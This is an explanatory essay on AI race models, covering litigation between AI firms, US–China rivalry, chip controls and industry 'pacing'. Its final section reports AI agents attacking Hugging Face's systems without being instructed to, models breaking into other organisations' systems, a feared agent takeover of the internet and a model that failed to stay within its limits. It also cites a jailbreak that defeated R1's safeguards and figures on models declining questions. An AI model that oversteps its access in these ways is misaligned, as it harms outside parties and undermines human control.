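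### Musk's lawsuits

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, among others, of "stealing a charity". He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the jury's advisory verdict.

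No court has decided whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Jurors were to skip that question on the verdict form if they found that the claims were filed too late, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026). By August 2026 the court had not issued the separate final judgment Musk had requested so he could appeal immediately. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims remained open, and in July the judge had appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case.

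One antitrust claim is that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted OpenAI's investors from funding its competitors. If so, they prevented shared ownership that could lower enmity between developers, at least among investors. The judge doubted the remaining claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for more argument before deciding them.

Musk's companies have brought two other cases. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. Blumberg reports in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on* that a San Francisco judge dismissed the case twice and that xAI gave notice of an appeal. In the other, X Corp and xAI claim in a Texas court that OpenAI and Apple conspired to protect their positions in chatbots and smartphones. Apple settled in September 2026, and the trial against OpenAI is due to start on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó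 para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

The lawsuits show hostility but reveal little about *e*. OpenAI's lawyer called the Oakland case a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor, and companies in ordinary markets sue one another for commercial advantage. Musk may also sincerely believe that OpenAI betrayed its donors. Neither motive shows how much risk of disaster he would accept to keep OpenAI from winning.

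A team can also use a lawsuit to slow a rival without cutting its own precautions, an option the 2013 model doesn't allow. A suit that held the leader back could still make the race more dangerous, because it would narrow the gap between teams, as copying the leader's methods does.

Despite the personal feud between Musk and Altman, the two sides also do business with each other. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, owns the coding tool Grok Build, formerly called Cursor. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to the tool, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. On 2 December it reversed the decision and signed a new agreement with stronger protections, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

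### Rivals that test each other's models

Developers have also set up ways to cooperate on safety. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and shared standards. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. A large company gives up little by joining, so membership is weak evidence of low enmity, but the exchange can help members judge one another's precautions.

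In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. Each relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of whether models invent facts, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

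A company's published praise for a competitor's model is more credible than praise for its own. The exercise could therefore reduce the kind of distrust that made both teams cut corners in the example with no enmity. It was less useful for judging each company's next model, because both companies tested models that were already on sale. It also gave neither company a share in the other's success, so it left the commercial part of enmity unchanged. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety tests.

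Cooperation of this kind can carry legal risks. In November 2026 a California judge refused to separate SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) from a proposed class action in which users accuse the leading AI platforms of breaking antitrust law by collaborating (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). If competitors fear such suits, they may avoid even the contacts that would reduce distrust.

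This record includes both hostility and cooperation, often between the same companies. It includes no case in which only enmity changed, so it can't be used to test the prediction about enmity separately from other factors.

### How enmity creates teams

The 2013 model treats enmity and the number of teams as separate factors. In practice, enmity has increased the number of teams. Fear of Google led to the creation of OpenAI, distrust of OpenAI's leaders led to the creation of Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI after OpenAI's other founders had refused him control.

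The model's payoffs can explain why enmity leads people to found rival teams. Suppose one team is fully careful, and an outsider could found a second that is equally strong and careful. Staying out is worth 1 − *e* to the outsider, where *e* is the outsider's enmity towards the existing team. Entering gives the outsider an even chance of winning and is worth 1 − *e*/2, a gain of *e*/2. That gain is 0.05 with an enmity of 0.1 and 0.25 with an enmity of 0.5. Starting a company takes money and effort, so in this case only outsiders with enough enmity will do it. Distrust can have the same effect. An outsider with no enmity who thinks the existing team has a 50% chance of causing a disaster also expects to gain 0.25 by entering.

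The prediction about enmity keeps the number of teams fixed and therefore understates enmity's effect. With no information, *µ* = 1 and two teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 0.75 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 33%. If the quarrel also leads to two new teams, the risk is 67%, and half of the increase comes from the new teams. If developers became less careful after such a split, an observer could not easily tell how much was due to hostility and how much to the extra competitors.

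The link also complicates the advice to merge teams. Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's leaders worked in one organisation until 2020, and their disagreement split it. A merger of teams that distrust each other may not last, and the people who leave take what they have learned with them.

New teams may also differ from the ones they left in their attitude to risk. The 2013 model assumes that all teams have the same attitude, so in that model a new company like Anthropic usually only adds danger. If Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, as its safety grades suggest, its founding makes the outcome safer if it wins, but may still make the race more dangerous if it loses, because the winner has a smaller lead.

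## The United States and China

An enmity close to 1 is easier to imagine between the United States and China than between OpenAI and Anthropic. States have no shared court above them, as the two companies do, and the loser of a contest between states may fear for its independence. But a race model fits two states only if they are pursuing the same goal, if reaching it first brings a decisive advantage, and if governments decide how careful their developers are.

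### Whether the two countries are in one race

American leaders often describe a race of this kind. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI before anyone else. Since October 2022 the United States has also restricted China's access to advanced chips, which makes sense mainly if the American government minds China catching up.

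In 2017, China's government announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) cites this goal as a sign of a dangerous competition. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" programme, published in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science and public services. It sets adoption targets for AI devices and software agents of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Competition over adoption is closer to ordinary economic competition than to a tournament that only the first to finish wins, because one country's hospitals can adopt AI without stopping the other's from doing so.

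The United States has also done less than the commission proposed. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with comparisons to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

Private companies also make most of the decisions. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. These figures leave out much of the Chinese state's spending, but in both countries companies train the leading models and decide how long to test them. Governments influence these decisions through chips, contracts and law, and they could do more. Stafford and Trager point out that the United States can nationalise technologies that matter to its security, and the Chinese state already has close ties to its technology companies.

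It is therefore much less certain that the two states are racing than that their companies are. But at least one government believes that the winner would gain a decisive prize, and that belief can affect its behaviour even if the prize doesn't exist.

### A laggard that gambles

In the 2013 model under public information, a narrower gap between the top two teams makes the race more dangerous, unless the leader is still far enough ahead to take full care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a narrower gap between states can make the race less dangerous.

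In their model, each of two states has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to bring victory, but if the state's knowledge is below level 3, it is also more likely to cause a disaster that hits both states. More knowledge makes the same version safer to deploy, and at level 3 there is no risk of disaster. After each period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1. Adding 1 to each gives the payoffs of the 2013 model.

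A simplified example shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose the leader will win safely if the laggard waits, so waiting is worth 1 − *e* to the laggard. The laggard could instead deploy a crude version at once, with a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of disaster and a 60% chance that nothing happens and the leader wins after all. The gamble is worth

0.3 + 0.6 × (1 − *e*),

which is more than 1 − *e* if enmity is above 0.25. If the crude version has only a 5% chance of winning, enmity must be above 0.67. A laggard gambles, then, if it is hostile enough and its inferior technology is good enough.

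If this laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, with a risk of disaster of perhaps 1% instead of 10%. The closer race is then safer. But if a laggard was too weak or too friendly to take the risk before, catching up makes it more dangerous, because it now has a version worth deploying. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two states, and when a disaster mainly harms the state that caused it.

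Since 2022, China has looked more like the laggard that waits. No existing AI model, American or Chinese, could plausibly give a state a decisive advantage, so China has no reason yet to gamble for one. That could change as AI systems become more powerful, even if the gap between the countries stays the same.

In the model, safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% both can wait for better knowledge. Under the model's rules, the overall risk works out to about 4% when the chance per attempt is 21%. If researchers lower that chance to 16%, the overall risk rises to about 17%, because the states stop waiting. This result assumes that the states reach the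 safest equilibrium available.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, safety research can reduce the danger. When enmity is high, states may already be deploying their riskiest versions, so making those versions safer helps. A large enough improvement helps at any level of enmity. Lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, as in the 2013 model. They also suggest that other countries could sometimes reduce the danger by helping a desperate laggard catch up, or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But they think it may be better to reduce the hostility itself.

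### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager ask whether a leader could persuade a laggard to leave the race. Paying the laggard does not work unless someone can enforce the deal. A laggard that receives a lump sum can take the money and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has no reason to keep paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten it, and the laggard foresees this.

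Sharing discoveries avoids the problem because it keeps the laggard close. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can resume racing with a reasonable chance of success, so the leader has a lasting reason to keep its word. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's failed experiments. Stafford and Trager show that the deal can survive even if neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

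Whether a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If small advances in AI are worth little by themselves, the leader can persuade the laggard to agree when the gap is large enough. If small advances are worth more and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard must be close enough to force the leader to bargain. When the prize is large, a deal sometimes requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

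Stafford and Trager cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and receive help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Other causes contributed, including American promises to defend allies. Some critics think the civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons.

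The United States and China have no such deal. The United States has sold China some chips, but for money, not in exchange for restraint. American companies guard their training methods, so the government would have to obtain them before it could trade them. Chinese companies, although behind, publish the weights of many of their models for everyone, including American competitors. An AI deal would also be harder to define than the nuclear one, because it is easier to tell a power reactor from a bomb than a commercial AI model from a step towards AGI.

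### Whether a shared disaster deters

Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects to be destroyed if it attacks and to survive if it doesn't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the economist David Tan argues that a state racing to build AGI has no similar assurance that it will be safe if it holds back. The state that comes second gets almost nothing if the winner's AGI works, and suffers as much as the winner if the AGI causes a catastrophe. The harm from a catastrophe therefore doesn't affect a state's choice between going first and waiting, just as it didn't affect the choice of the firms described earlier that race at an expected loss. Tan infers that smaller disasters wouldn't work as warnings either, since the winner would still take everything.

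Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose model Tan discusses, reach the opposite result. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected loss from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan attributes the difference to timing. The two states in their model choose whether to race at all, while in his the race has already begun and each state assumes the other will rush.

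The choice between these models therefore depends on what each government believes about the other. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not yet determined to race to superintelligence, fear of a disaster can still keep both countries from racing. An American dash for AGI could change that by convincing China that restraint would achieve nothing.

Tan finds two ways to restore caution. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for twice its own loss, because in a two-player race the other player loses as much. The other is for the winner to share the prize. Liability might restrain a company, but no court could collect such a sum from the United States or China. A sufficiently powerful winner could also refuse to share the prize, as noted earlier for the windfall clause.

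### How far behind China is

All these game-theoretic models depend on the gap between the leader and the laggard. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that every model at the top of its capabilities index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had taken seven months on average to match the American record, with a range of four to 14 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that models with downloadable weights trailed closed ones by four to eight months. The institute relied on outside data for this estimate, so the two findings may not be independent.

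The institute's figure by itself is weak evidence about China, because American and European companies also publish weights and some Chinese models are closed. Both estimates also depend on public tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on known questions, and a model trained on a stronger model's answers may match its test scores more closely than its general ability. Both estimates cover only released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

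A lead of seven months is still long compared with the lead of any one American company over the others, which has lasted weeks. The leader's most dangerous rival may therefore be another American company, even if the leader fears China more. This follows from the formula for public information if the level of enmity can differ between rivals. The leader can be as careful as *Δ*/*e*, its lead over a rival divided by the enmity between them, without tempting that rival to overtake it. The rival with the smallest *Δ*/*e* therefore limits how careful the leader can be.

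| Rival | Leader's advantage | Rival's enmity | Highest safety level that keeps the rival behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Chinese company | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

With these invented values, competition from the American rival limits the leader's safety level to 0.33, even though the Chinese rival is three times as hostile. If the two American companies agreed not to race each other, the leader could raise its level to 0.44, at which point competition from the Chinese rival would prevent further increases. Competition with China can therefore rule out later safety improvements without ruling out the first ones.

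### Chip controls

The United States has tried to widen the gap by keeping the best chips for training AI away from China. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, which suggests the controls had some effect. But American policy has changed direction several times. By November 2026, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

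| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips | Less |
| October 2023 | Extend the restrictions to weaker versions designed for China | Less |
| April 2025 | Require a licence for the H20, another weaker version | Less |
| August 2025 | Allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | More |
| December 2025 | Announce H200 sales to approved buyers for a 25% share | More |
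| November 2026 | Tighten the rules, including on chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries | Less |

If the controls do widen America's lead, the 2013 model predicts that the leader will be more careful. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. Raising its lead to 0.4 raises that level to 0.8. But the leader's choice depends on the laggard's enmity rather than its own, and controls can increase the laggard's enmity. If they raise China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.67, the leader's safety level falls back to 0.6, and any further increase in enmity makes the race more dangerous than it was without controls. In Stafford and colleagues' model, controls could push a laggard so far back that it gives up, or turn an evenly matched rival into a desperate one.

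Nobody can say which effect has been larger, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done if they had kept buying the best chips. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lag shows only that Chinese developers were close behind after a little over three years of controls. The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was ordering few H200s while it built up its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

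Trade and politics can explain the changes at least as well as the logic of a race. A government focused only on its lead wouldn't sell better chips for a quarter of the revenue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the tightening of November 2026 followed allegations of Chinese spying connected with Nvidia's chief executive, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested that month that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Such a delay would preserve a gap without trying to stop China altogether.

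China has threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. It controls much of the supply of several minerals that chipmakers need. The race models don't include such countermeasures, although a laggard that can slow the leader down has less need to take risks.

### DeepSeek's release

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025 came closest to suddenly changing what Americans knew about the gap with China. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Trump called the model a wake-up call for American industry. DeepSeek said that the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, had cost less than $6 million. That figure excluded earlier experiments, staff and buying the chips, so it understated the full cost of development.

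Americans disagreed about what R1 meant for policy. Dario Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important, because a Chinese company that could do so much with limited chips would do more with better ones. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked the federal government to protect developers from a patchwork of state laws. This is direct evidence that a company used a foreign rival's success to argue for fewer rules, though a company facing new rules has reason to use any argument that works.

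The largest cut in federal safety rules came on the day R1 was released, when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. R1's release can't have caused the revocation, because the Republican party had promised it in its platform the previous July.

### Safety rules in the two countries

The Trump administration has since cited foreign competition when opposing AI rules. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump issued one that made American dominance in AI official policy. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that the country was in a race with adversaries and that its companies needed freedom from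 burdensome regulation to win.

Race models predict this, and the government itself cited China as a reason. But the Biden administration faced the same rival, and it began the chip controls while also adding reporting requirements for developers. Rivalry with China is therefore compatible with at least two policies, and the change of president explains the switch between them better than any change in China's capability. Race models also don't explain why California and New York passed safety laws while federal officials warned against them.

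China has had binding national rules on chatbots since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, the developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Since September 2025, Chinese companies have also had to label content made by AI.

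On paper, these rules require more before a release than American federal law does. Most of the 31 risks, however, concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial wrongdoing. The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a laboratory could build a very powerful system for internal use without these checks. The rules show that the Chinese state can make its companies accept delay, but not that it uses this power to prevent the kind of disaster in the race models.

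Chinese officials have begun to address such disasters in documents that don't bind companies. The second version of a national framework for AI safety, published in September 2025, lists the loss of human control among the risks of AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry association.

China has loosened rules too. The first draft of the chatbot rules, in April 2023, would have required developers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective measures to improve the data, and added the exemption for internal systems. The stated aim was to balance development with security, and the text did not mention the United States. Singer and Sheehan (2025), researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, argue that Chinese leaders tend to regulate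 AI more strictly when they feel confident about the economy and China's technology, and less strictly when they feel weak.

If that is right, China should become more careful as it catches up, like the hostile laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. The labelling rules and the revised framework did follow DeepSeek's success. But Singer and Sheehan's explanation is that a confident government worries less about slowing its own industry, which could be true even if China had not been gambling before.

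Tests of Chinese models give some evidence of weaker precautions. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, reported that a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The center works for a competing government, and the White House had asked it to examine Chinese models. However, R1's weights are public, so others can repeat such tests on it.

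### Does talk of a race create one?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. The description can make cooperation look naive, crowd out discussion of how to use the technology well, and persuade other countries to start racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh developed the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which finds little evidence that China's government was pursuing a decisive lead in AGI.

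The first two-team example shows when this criticism would be right. Suppose enmity is 0.2 instead of 0.6, and each team can again choose only full care or a safety level of 0.8.

| | Team B takes full care | Team B cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Team A takes full care** | A 0.90, B 0.90 | A 0.64, B 0.80 |
| **Team A cuts to 0.8** | A 0.80, B 0.64 | A 0.72, B 0.72 |

Each team now prefers to be careful if the other is careful and to cut safety if the other cuts. This gives two equilibria, one safe and one unsafe, and which one occurs depends on what each team expects the other to do. A team cuts only if it thinks the other is more than about 56% likely to cut, so a speech that raises this estimate from 40% to 70% starts a race that neither team wanted. At an enmity of 0.6, each team cuts whatever it believes, so talking about the race makes no difference. The threshold between these two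 cases in this example is an enmity of 0.4.

Critics of the race narrative therefore have to claim both that the rhetoric is exaggerated and that the two governments would prefer mutual restraint if they trusted each other to keep to it. At higher levels of enmity, rhetoric might still matter by raising enmity further, but the governments would already be racing.

The United States and China would be competing over AI even if politicians stopped calling it a race. Chinese companies train comparable models within months of American ones, both armed forces want AI, and each government spends heavily on the chips it needs. But two countries can compete over capability without either lowering its safety level, as they do in many industries. The game-theoretic models predict lower safety levels, which depend on what each side believes as well as on what its laboratories can do. Correcting a false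 belief may still not end a race, as the American missile build-up described earlier suggests.

Rendall and colleagues add that a race could harm the United States even without an AI disaster. The United States might lose, and fear of a coming shift in the balance of power could also provoke a war. A state might attack while it still could, particularly if it thought that AI would soon expose its submarines and mobile missiles to its rival. In the 2013 model, a team can respond to a rival's lead only by taking less care, so the model's disaster risk doesn't include the risk of such a war.

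### Refusing brakes and opening a dialogue

In September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump refused because of China. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told reporters the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way. On 26 September he said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in its coverage of his summit with Xi Jinping, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

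China's government did not welcome the companies' appeal either. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition", TechRadar reports. Amodei's essay in favour of slowing down had also described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, so Guo may have been objecting to how the essay presented China. His words don't show that China would reject a slowdown that applied equally to both countries.

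The United States and China held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

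*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical. The American statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next meeting was due by November. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that three days later Guo confirmed that China wanted to continue the talks but said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

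In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the United States wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reports. Such an exchange could reduce the distrust that makes even friendly teams cut corners. But it also carries the risk that Stafford and colleagues warn about, since a small improvement in safety could persuade a cautious state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. The incident channel carries less of that risk, because it helps the two governments deal with an accident without making any system safer to deploy.

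Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. This would go further than the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. That detail comes from the American side. In the Chinese account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called more generally for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

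The military promise and the incident channel could make an accidental war less likely, but they do not limit how fast companies develop AI or how long they test it, so the safety level in the race models would stay the same. Bessent said that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

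Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful handling, but that the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi had presented China that July as a champion of open-source AI and international cooperation. This position also suits a country that is behind, since shared technology and common rules would limit the leading country's advantage.

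Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that the two countries could create safeguards together and that "whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes the Chinese economist Cui Fan, who thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The two aims are compatible in the 2013 model, where a leader with a secure advantage can be careful and still win. However, China would have to accept staying second, which the chip controls make harder.

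On the day of the summit, the two governments still had to settle how the incident channel would work, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

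## Slowing down together

The agreements between the United States and China leave the pace of AI development to the companies. In 2026 several of them called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up. Teams in the 2013 model cannot agree to this, because each chooses its safety level only once. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only as a possible way out of the equilibrium.

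In the opening two-team example, a team that breaks an agreement on full care raises its expected payoff from 0.70 to 0.80, and the other team can't respond because it has already chosen. An agreement can hold without outside enforcement only if each team can see what the other does and react before the race ends.

### Two firms that can change speed

Fudenberg and Koh model a race of this kind. At every moment, two firms each choose a speed of development, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which determines how fast their capability grows. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while both are at or below the threshold. Once either firm exceeds it, both face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on how far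 the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it never falls as that distance grows. After a pause, the danger continues until the threshold catches up with the existing AI.

If a firm develops at speed *a* and its rival at speed *b*, the firm's profits grow at the rate

*αa* − *βb*,

where *α* is greater than *β*. For an invented example, let *α* be 0.30 a year, *β* 0.20 and *g* 0.5. A firm that paces moves at speed 0.5, level with the threshold. Its profits then grow at these yearly rates.

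| | Rival races | Rival paces |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm races** | 10% | 20% |
| **Firm paces** | −5% | 5% |

If both firms slow from racing to pacing, each gives up 5 points of growth. A firm that slows while its rival races gives up 15. A constant hazard reduces expected profits in the same way as slower growth, so these two losses divide the possible hazard rates into three ranges.

| Hazard above the threshold | Equilibria | Reason |
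|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Both firms prefer racing together to pacing together |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing together, but a firm that slows alone loses |
| Above 15% | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival races |

In general the limits are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

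Pacing can last in the middle region because each firm can respond to the other. If one speeds up, the other does too, so the first gains no real lead and both end up in a race neither wanted. But if each expects the other to race regardless, racing is the best reply. Pacing and racing are therefore both equilibria, as they were in the earlier example of two friendly states, where talk of a race could start one.

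Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader holds back. Fudenberg and Koh give an example from the middle region in which the leader has a small advantage. If the leader races at once, it expects a payoff of 0.345 per unit of its current profit flow. If it paces until its rival draws level and the rival then keeps racing, it expects 0.340. The same formulas give 0.370 if the rival paces too. So slowing down first is worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace too.

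If its advantage were about three times as large, the leader would do better to keep racing than to slow down immediately, even if the rival were certain to slow down too, because the leader would have more to lose by waiting. Close competition therefore makes restraint easier in this model, whereas it makes the race more dangerous in the 2013 model with public information. The leader also keeps racing if the threshold is too far behind, since a pause would then mean a long wait in danger.

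Faster safety progress and a higher hazard favour pacing, as does patience if the hazard rises with distance. Rapid profit growth favours racing. If racing tripled profits every year and pacing multiplied them by 1.73, both firms would prefer to race unless the chance of disaster was at least about 42% a year. No company can expect its profits to keep tripling forever, but in a boom the sales lost to a slowdown are a strong reason to race.

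The firms in this model care only about their own profits, and a disaster costs them nothing except future income. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

### When a rival can hide its progress

Developers can use a new model internally for months before rivals see it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay before a firm's new capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly stops pacing can build a lead during the delay and keep it after the rival finds out and starts racing too.

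Suppose the firms in the invented example discount future profits by 12% a year. With a hazard of 5.5%, pacing lasts only if the delay is shorter than about eight and a half months. The limit rises to 17 months at a hazard of 6% and to almost eight years at 10%. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that knowledge of a close rival can make a race more dangerous, but teams can use the knowledge differently in the two cases. In a race with a single choice, a team can only adjust its own precautions to its rival's strength. When firms can keep responding, a team can also catch a rival that breaks away, and expecting to be caught deters the rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could shorten the delay.

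### July to December 2026

During a security test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's autonomous agents, without being told to, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems. In the same month, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

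The first pauses followed in August, when OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier forms of training for several weeks.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the whole industry should slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what uncontrolled agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

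Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a statement quoted in Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote that pacing meant progressing more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could, but not stopping. OpenAI had begun to write a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before large training runs that it expected to make a model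 much more capable. Altman also thought companies could start without new laws or an exemption from competition law, though Amodei had warned that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

Later in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved a model planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

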